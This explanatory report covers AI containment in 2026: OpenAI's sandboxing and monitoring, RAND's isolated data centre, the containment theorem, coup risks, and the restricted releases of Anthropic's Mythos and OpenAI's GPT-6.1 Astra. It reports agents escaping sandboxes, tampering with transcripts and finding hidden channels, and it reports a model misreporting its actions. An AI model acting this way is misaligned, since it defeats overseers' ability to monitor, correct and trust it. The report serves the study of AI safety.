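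Monitoring is supposed to catch what the barriers miss. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when about a day passed between the discovery of working Hugging Face passwords and the break-in, but it may be too slow for a model that can do as much damage in ten minutes.

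Monitors also need records that the agents can't alter. Some of the agents in July tried to tamper with their transcripts. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September therefore recommend storing the records in a form that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend testing the stored web for weaknesses, since the models use it constantly and it could become a weak point like the installation service.

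OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its best hacking models attack them. The models still found ways out of the virtual machines, hidden ways for agents to communicate, and limited internet access through almost every service that had kept an outside connection. OpenAI fixed many of these weaknesses, tightened the network restrictions and reported the flaws to the software's makers. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors detecting them. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would catch, so the barrier depends on the monitors working.

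The testers also have to keep up with the models inside. If today's best model can't get out, that is good evidence about models of similar ability, but much weaker evidence about the next one. OpenAI therefore treats this testing as continuous and has reserved substantial computing power for it. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. People would then rely on AI to contain AI, and would need a way to tell whether the testing models were reporting everything they found.

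### What the isolation costs

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, but the measurable delays look fairly short relative to the pace of AI research. The August and September pauses together lasted at most 25 days, and neither stopped all of the company's work.

OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory that monitored everything could therefore do about 83% as much work as before. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, software improvements would make up for that loss in about two months. Monitoring would therefore delay the software loop slightly without changing how quickly it accelerates.

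The drawbacks of leaving the live web are harder to measure. OpenAI says neither training nor "most evaluation" needs it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model can learn to find and read pages from a stored copy of the web, but a stored copy is less suited to teaching it to handle a price that changes during a booking or a person who answers an email, so engineers have to simulate these. Nobody outside the company knows how well models trained this way perform compared with models trained on the live web.

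Offline training may also make models less safe. In Anthropic's tests, Claude attacked real companies when told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. A model that used only copies of websites during training might likewise treat a real website as practice. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, which could help reveal this problem. No one has yet published evidence on whether offline training makes it worse.

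A true air gap would be far more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating the data centres from the internet would in effect mean housing research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever the centres are. He doubted that the security gain would justify such an enormous burden for a company that did it alone. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports his objection alongside a similar one from an OpenAI security engineer, who said that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test training environments, and that training runs depend on many tools and services.

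Adler's objection is compatible with OpenAI's claim that training does not need the live internet, because the claim is about the model's access to web pages and the objection is about researchers' access to the computers. A stored copy can supply the web pages a model needs to practise on, but researchers still need to connect to the computers to start experiments, fix them and read the results. OpenAI removed the model's connection to the live internet but, after July, still kept some outside links for measurements, records and logins. Its offline training is therefore much stricter than the July sandboxes, but it still relies on software to enforce the separation. The data centre design that the research organisation RAND published in 2026 uses physical isolation instead.

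OpenAI's tests weaken one part of Adler's case. If agents could get limited internet access through almost every service that had kept an outside link, physically removing those links would meaningfully improve security. His argument about a company acting alone is stronger. Its researchers would have to relocate or work more slowly while its rivals carried on as before. A rule for every laboratory would remove that disadvantage, although each would still have to pay for the move.

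### What offline training leaves alone

Offline training is meant to stop a model from taking unauthorised actions on outside systems while it is learning, when its developers know least about how it will behave. Most of the 2026 incidents did not happen during training.

| Incident | What the model was doing | Should it have been offline? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, from May | Training | Yes |
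| Hugging Face break-in, July | Evaluation | Yes |
| Anthropic's four incidents, reported in July and September | Evaluation | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | Evaluation | No |
| OpenAI's lapse of 20 September | Training | Yes |
| Anthropic's milder cases, reported in October | Mostly evaluation, some use by staff | No |

In four of the six rows, a rule against internet access already applied and failed, so another rule would have made no difference without stronger enforcement. In the other two, the models were allowed online but were not in training. OpenAI's policy would therefore have prevented these incidents only through the improved barriers and monitoring that came with it. Anthropic's rule would have covered many of the October cases, since it applies to evaluations. But Anthropic's four earlier incidents began when someone set up a test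 incorrectly, and a new rule doesn't prevent that.

Training continues. Both companies have slowed some work and held back some models, "but neither is stopping", as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) put it. The software loop can also continue behind the same barriers. The models that test OpenAI's security have to be excellent at hacking, so the company has a further reason to keep improving that skill. Offline training could even speed up development if it reassures managers or governments enough that they permit training runs they would otherwise have delayed.

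The isolation also ends before most people encounter the model. OpenAI trains its models on a stored web so that they can later use the real one. Its Dots agents browse and operate applications for their users, and its programming agent Codex can run on a customer's computer. As models move from research to use by staff and then by the public, OpenAI relies less on sandboxes and more on training them to behave well and on controls around the finished product. An aim that a model never revealed offline could therefore first appear on the live internet.

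Companies can delay that moment by holding a model back, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Mythos. In November, OpenAI was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and still banned live internet access during training. The company says it will keep the ban until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

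## RAND's 2026 design for an isolated data centre

OpenAI's offline training relies on software to keep models off the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes buildings in which hardware and layout would enforce the separation. Inference means running a finished model rather than training one. RAND designed the buildings to stop foreign governments from stealing or altering the models inside, not to stop a model from escaping. The software would be fixed and there would be few outside connections, so the design still comes close to the case of advanced AI that has no network access and does not modify itself.

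### Security Level 5

The buildings in RAND's design are meant to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND (2024) defined in a report on protecting model weights. Each level specifies the kind of attack that a system must be able to stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic staff training |
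| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Four layers, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers, a completely isolated network |

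The definitions of the first four levels describe systems that can "likely" stop these attackers. The SL5 definition is weaker and describes a system that someone could "plausibly" claim stops them. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a great power that had made the theft a priority.

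In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which found that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories could stop a state from stealing weights. Yet RAND now believes that proven technologies are enough to build its secure data centres. RAND's two judgements are easier to reconcile because the task is now narrower. A building that only runs finished models for a few users can do without most of the connections and frequent changes that an AI laboratory needs. But RAND's published strategy recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so nobody has yet shown that such a building would withstand a determined state.

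### What each part is for

The design divides the building's computers into separate areas, or realms. One realm might hold the weights while another receives users' questions. An attacker who broke into the second realm would still have to get past another barrier to reach the weights.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A centre that answers questions has to let data in and out, but designers can give each direction its own one-way path. Such a centre is not completely cut off, and its safety depends on how little data the remaining paths can carry and who controls them.

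RAND also wants formal verification of the rules for exchanging data between realms. Formal verification proves mathematically that a component does what its designers specified, much as Lean checks a theorem. A proof can cover every message an attacker might send, whereas tests can try only some of them. Proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, which is one reason to leave out every feature the building doesn't need. As with Lean, a proof doesn't protect against a danger that the specification leaves out.

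Fixed software serves the same purpose. Every update gives an attacker a chance to insert malicious code, and a proof about one version does not automatically cover the next. The drawback is slow repairs. Under the 2024 benchmark for SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to investigate a critical fault.

Restrictions on physical access are meant to stop people from carrying data out or equipment in. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. The SL5 benchmark therefore requires supervision of everyone who enters, regular inspection of devices and the removal of most means of communication from the hardware.

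These measures make the building awkward to use, and RAND recommends such a building only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) treat the trade-off between security and ease of use as central to the design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides about protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They identify the losses an owner wants to avoid before considering particular attackers, then weigh protection against availability, connectivity, the movement of materials and the presence of people.

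Limits on output show why the right compromise depends on the users. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If a hardware limit let out only 1,000 characters a second, a terabyte would take about 32 years to leave. The same limit would allow a page of text every three seconds, enough to keep more than a hundred full-time readers busy. But if a million copies each wrote a page every 20 seconds, as in Amodei's example, their legitimate output would reach a terabyte in about two hours. A strict limit therefore hinders legitimate use very little when people read all the output, but a great deal when other programs use it. RAND's experts argued fiercely about such limits in 2024. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard, while others said they would not work and would seriously hinder legitimate use.

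### Protecting a model and containing it

Some measures that keep attackers out also help keep an AI in, because limiting a data centre's connections to the outside obstructs traffic in both directions. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that installed software, and a data centre with fixed software would not need such a service while the model was running.

A designer can protect a model by treating it as a valuable object, but has to treat it as a possible adversary in order to contain it. RAND's design protects the integrity of the weights and of the data that pass through the model, meaning that nobody has changed them without permission. This does not ensure that the model's answers are true or that it has no hidden aim. If somebody gave the model such an aim during training, protecting the weights from changes would also preserve that aim.

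The two goals conflict over secrecy. RAND wants to keep users' questions and the model's answers confidential, which makes sense if the questions concern a military crisis. Containment requires someone to check that material for signs of deception or misuse. Trusted monitors could do this inside the data centre, but each would be another person a foreign agency might recruit.

The building also protects only the copy inside it. If the laboratory that trained the model keeps another copy on ordinary servers, a thief can steal that one instead. The 2024 report lists less secure copies as one way attackers bypass a strong defence. An owner would also have to secure the training site and delete or lock away every other copy.

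No feedback loop needs to operate inside the building. Nobody trains a successor there, the model's weights stay the same, and the number of chips changes only when people deliver more. Questions, answers and maintenance staff cross the boundary. The chips and the people who act on the answers limit the speed of progress. A single building like this therefore resembles the sealed research centre, with fewer users and stricter guards. It would not pass the speed test unless its answers led to much faster progress outside.

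### What the containment theorem proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a theorem from computer science to argue that the limits of computation make total containment impossible in principle, which might seem to make all such buildings futile.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a new program that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, the new program runs forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever", so H is wrong either way.

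Alfonseca and colleagues then imagined a procedure called Harm(R, D), which always determines correctly whether running a program R on data D will harm people. To show that it can't exist, they took an arbitrary program T with input I and built a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. When T stops, do something that harms people.

The proof assumes that running T by itself has no effect on the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. Anyone who had the Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. This would work for every T and every I, which would mean solving the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will do harm.

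The theorem does not rule out a correct answer about a particular program. A program that adds two numbers and stops is clearly harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues give a harder example, the "busy beaver" problem, which asks which of the simple abstract machines with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before stopping. No single method solves it for every number of states. In 2021 the five-state case was still open because mathematicians could not prove that about 40 machines would run forever. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it in 2024. Judging a modern AI model is far harder than analysing any of these machines, but the theorem alone doesn't make it impossible.

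The theorem also does not show that an isolated machine must leak. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A strategy that blocks everything would prevent the harm without predicting anything, and it fails their definition only because it also blocks harmless programs. An air gap similarly blocks all network traffic, including useful messages as well as attacks. Alfonseca and colleagues assume in their proof that an isolated machine does no harm.

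The result matters more when people decide whether to release a machine or act on its answers, because no test can be both fully general and always right. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests may still be useful, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. They point out that people run billions of programs on connected computers without proof that the programs are safe, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

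They also dismiss formal verification as a way to contain a superintelligence, because it works only for highly restricted programs, and a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would not be restricted enough. This is a fair objection to verifying the model itself, but RAND would apply formal methods to the components around it, which engineers can make as simple as they like. Engineers can prove that a gate passes only messages of a certain length and format, even if nobody can predict what the model will write. The proof would not cover what a reader does with those messages.

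### Seven dangers behind an air gap

The benefit of an air gap depends on which danger it is meant to guard against. The judgements below assume that the physical separation works as intended.

| Danger | Would an air gap prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Mostly | Remote attackers have no connection through which to copy terabytes of data, but insiders can still help them |
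| Outside tampering | Partly | Nobody can alter the model remotely, but someone may have tampered with the weights or equipment before they arrived |
| Unauthorised network action | Yes, beyond the gap | The model has no connection to outside computers, though it may still reach others on the same isolated network |
| Misuse by the operators | No | The operators already have permission to use the model |
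| Harmful or misleading output | No | The building exists to let answers out, and people may believe or carry out bad ones |
| Improvement inside | No | The software loop can run on the chips and data already on site |
| Parallel work elsewhere | No | Other laboratories can build similar models on their own machines |

Several measures in RAND's design go further than an air gap. For example, limits on suppliers reduce the risk of tampering before delivery, and keeping the software fixed rules out improving the AI inside the data centre. Keeping the software fixed requires enforcement if the operators want to change it and have enough chips to train a model.

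MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for inspectors to check what computations a site's machines have done. The operators first commit to a record of those computations, so they can't change it later. Inspectors then choose some entries at random, repeat those computations on trusted machines and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false and the inspectors checked 300 entries, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding no false ones. Inspectors could also use the system to distinguish training from inference and confirm that a site used only approved models. The system also relies on air gaps, physical monitoring and memory wiping to stop operators from hiding work outside the record.

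Discoveries about how to build better AI are harder to guard than model weights, because a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation, which no limit on data traffic would stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect these discoveries. The protective measures therefore include restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and some would take years to prepare. Even perfect secrecy would only delay rivals, because they could make the same discovery themselves.

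### Operators who use the model to take power

The people who control the data centre may be more dangerous than a thief. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this possibility. Seizing power now requires help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could seize power with far fewer people.

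The three identified several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Developers might also build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which no one else would notice until the systems had spread through the government and army. Or a small group might gain exclusive access to a model that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

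An air gap does nothing about the first of these and could make the last one worse. RAND recommends its design for national security, where a model's most dangerous abilities would be most useful. The building would keep out foreign spies, but it would make it harder for judges, legislators and journalists to learn what the operators had asked the model to do. Strong security helps against secret loyalties by making unauthorised changes to a model harder, but it can't help if senior people authorised the change.

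RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, since each additional person is another possible thief. Davidson and his colleagues, however, saw danger in giving a small group sole control of a powerful model. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a person can use a model or inspect its records without being able to copy its weights. A government could give a few engineers access to the weights and require approval from a court or a parliamentary committee for the most dangerous requests. Records that operators can't alter would also help if someone independent of the operators had the right to read them.

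*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends similar checks, including rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of the most powerful capabilities among independent bodies. These are easier to introduce before a single group controls the only model with those capabilities, because a leader who already commands the guards, the auditors and the machines has little reason to obey a rule against a coup.

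After a successful coup, the operators might still be able to switch off every machine, so humanity would not have lost control to AI. But nearly everyone else would have lost the practical ability to influence what happened next. If "people" in the control test means the public, the transition could pass the test even if the model never changed itself, reached a network or disobeyed an order.

### One facility for the whole world

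RAND's design assumes that the data centre has an owner with rivals. A more ambitious proposal is to concentrate the most advanced AI work at one internationally controlled site. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, described such a site, which he called the "island", in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay for the Financial Times. According to *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best Approach* (2023), developers would experiment there under controlled and supervised conditions.

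Hogarth's island would be air-gapped, and governments would ban attempts to build such systems anywhere else. Companies could sell the results only after showing that they were safe. He cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as evidence that governments can run advanced research together without a profit motive. Hogarth also asked companies to cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept government oversight, according to Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023).

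Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a similar proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Only their consortium could develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits.

The ban is the main addition in both proposals. It addresses parallel work elsewhere, which isolating a single laboratory cannot affect. It would also remove some of the pressure to hurry, because the site would have no legal competitor. Several governments would supervise the operators, so no single leader could easily direct the model against the others. The governments could still collude, or one of them could seize the site.

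Unlike RAND's building, the island would be a place where researchers build more capable systems, so its software could not stay fixed and the software loop could run there. Even with an air gap, which would give more protection from theft, the island's supervisors would need to watch the research itself and decide how quickly it should proceed.

International staffing also makes the site harder to secure. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret American intelligence. A site with researchers from many countries would need a common vetting system, and governments that spy on one another would have to agree on it. Researchers could also take home ideas they learned there. Some of this sharing would be intended, since countries might join only if they expect to share the results, but it would weaken the ban if a member left and started its own project.

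A single site would be easy to find and attractive to attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists sabotage, theft and malicious modification among the dangers that an American security programme should address. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* treats theft and sabotage as immediate risks. Sabotage would matter less to a project whose members could tolerate delay than to one that hospitals and power grids already depended on. Theft would be worse, because it could give one country the combined work of all the members.

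The ban would work only if it were enforced. MIRI's kind of inspection can check known machines but can't find a hidden data centre, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales and unusually heavy electricity use. This evidence would be most useful while advanced training needs enormous numbers of chips, and less useful as better algorithms let smaller sites do the same work.

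## Claude Mythos, a model held back and then released

A developer that thinks its model is too dangerous can hold back only that model, unless governments everywhere ban such work. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The company gave access to only about 50 organisations. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the public.

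The model was restricted to a list of approved users but was not physically isolated. Partners used it through ordinary cloud services and could not download its weights. Restricting access this way makes misuse by strangers harder, but it doesn't affect what a model does in its developer's own tests. Mythos models were involved in some of the 2026 breaches during such tests.

### From 50 organisations to the public

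*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a data leak revealed the model's existence in March. Anthropic officially announced it on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous uses.

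The public version, Claude Fable 5, arrived together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Defenders should be able to fix flaws before attackers have similar models |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more | Many rivals will have such models within 6 to 12 months |
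| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic now considers its safeguards strong enough |
| 12 June | No customers (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | A US government order |
| 26 June | Some American organisations (Mythos 5) | The government approves their access |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) | The government has lifted its order |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | Different kinds of security work need different levels of access |

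The organisations added in June included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were ready.

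Anthropic said it had been improving them for months, and its head of product management for research told Nolan that the company released the model because it had become more confident in them. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. The timing does not prove that money decided the date, but outsiders had little way to judge what had changed in a week.

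The public received most of the model's general ability without its most dangerous skills. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company wanted to release the model quickly, so it made the classifiers broad, knowing they would also catch many harmless requests.

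Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both new models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

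Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its tests later confirmed this for several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the result covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the result is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep those flaws from attackers. The models returned after Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, and the company promised the government expanded early access to future models. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

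### What came out through the partners

Mythos Preview affected people who had never used it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the model and fixed 271 security flaws in a single release, Firefox 150. Shortly before, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The increase is about twelvefold, though some of it may come from a longer or more thorough search.

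Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Such totals can shrink once people check them. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

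Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company said that many of the reports were recent and that its count had probably missed some repairs. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

As in the sealed research centre, the model's work changed the outside world when people read its findings and acted on them. For partners whose rate of discovery rose tenfold, discovery reached the pace of the speed test within weeks, but repairs and technology as a whole did not.

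Software flaws also differ from theorems in that they become more dangerous when the wrong person learns of them. Even a fix can reveal where the flaw was. Developers usually wait about 45 days after releasing a fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

### How soon others caught up

OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's best-known results about a month after Anthropic announced the model. In April, Mythos completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. By May, GPT-5.5 had also completed it in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, so GPT-5.5 had not necessarily caught up overall.

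Large training runs take months, so OpenAI was almost certainly working on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, and limits on access to Mythos could not slow that work.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take somewhat longer to catch up. Published estimates put them about four months behind the best closed models in general, and put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A lag of four to seven months from April would mean that open-weight models match Mythos Preview on cyber tasks between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027. The estimated lag depends on which tests researchers use, and a model can match another's score on an exercise but still be worse at finding unknown flaws in real software.

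Attackers do not have to wait for a model as capable as Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI models carry out much of a break-in. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with Chinese models, which were cheap and had no obvious guardrails. Microsoft noted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) that the tool relies on existing techniques. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that these models can find new flaws as well as Mythos can. ARTEX's creator removed the original in October because of the abuse, but copies kept spreading.

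Anthropic, by contrast, could start disabling Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order, because the model ran only on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. By the control test, people had not lost control of that model. Nobody can disable an open-weight model in this way once thousands of people have downloaded it, and no single company can withdraw an ability that several others have developed.

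### A cancelled release and a model kept for training

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

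Anthropic had mainly feared what users might do with Mythos, while OpenAI was worried about how GPT-6.1 Astra itself behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had not met the company's standards for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. In some tests it did not describe its actions accurately, and it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Limiting access to approved users would not solve this problem, because a model can exceed its instructions for a trusted user too.

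OpenAI kept the base model, the version from before the training that shapes its behaviour, and planned to train it further. It had therefore given up a product while keeping the ability behind it, and a later version could have the same skills under a different name. OpenAI set no new release date, and GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased in November.

The cancellation is good evidence that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of a planned launch, even shortly before its own developer conference. But OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier and could keep selling it.

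### The pressure to release

A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue while competitors sell theirs, but restricting a model is much easier before customers have built their work around it. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and priced it at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Three days after the launch, the company described Fable 5 as a commercial model for hundreds of millions of people.

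Armies and intelligence agencies would want such models for attack as well as defence, because a system that finds flaws in their own country's power grid could find them in an enemy's. Anthropic argued in April that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The order of 12 June is consistent with that goal, since it barred foreign nationals from using the models but let Americans use them. Even if a developer refused to sell a model to the public, a state could run it in an isolated facility of the kind RAND proposes.

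Commercial and military demand therefore limit how long a voluntary restriction is likely to last. A company that expects its rivals to catch up within a year may conclude that if it waits longer, it will lose customers and the ability will become available anyway.

### What a few months are worth

A delay can still be useful. When Anthropic announced the restriction, the software developer Willison thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Attackers can't use a flaw on machines that already have the fix, so each flaw that defenders fix first is a lasting gain. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software's developers don't yet know about.

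Delaying a model's release helps more when defenders can fix flaws quickly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to repair. If users then need the customary 45 days to install the repair, the whole process takes about two months. The nine weeks before Fable 5's release were therefore just long enough to deal with flaws that partners found and reported in the first few days.

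Fable 5 blocked most requests about hacking, so defenders' head start lasted beyond its release, until attackers could get similar help elsewhere. If that took four to seven months, defenders could protect users from flaws found during roughly the first two to five months. This assumes that maintainers can keep up with the reports, but by late May they had fixed only one in seven of the serious flaws reported.

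The restriction also kept the model from many defenders. The June expansion brought the number of groups with access to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The chosen partners were a sensible place to start because repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them, but a hospital that wrote its own software got much less help.

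Defenders can also do damage by rushing repairs. In November 2026 a series of outages disrupted American flights, bank services and email. Cybersecurity experts and officials quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) thought hasty fixes for newly found flaws were probably a major factor. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

The link is unproven for most of the outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed an ordinary software bug, and Microsoft blamed a network upgrade. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one case that officials had publicly tied to AI, in which an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed while staff were repairing a flaw discovered with heavy AI assistance. None of this shows that Mythos caused an outage, but it suggests that a longer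 head start would also help by letting engineers test repairs before installing them.

Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for a venture capital firm, told CNA that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it does will depend partly on which flaws defenders fix first. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, fewer than one in seventy. The true number is surely higher, but a team that can predict which flaws attackers will choose can do a lot of good in a few months, even if it postpones most fixes.
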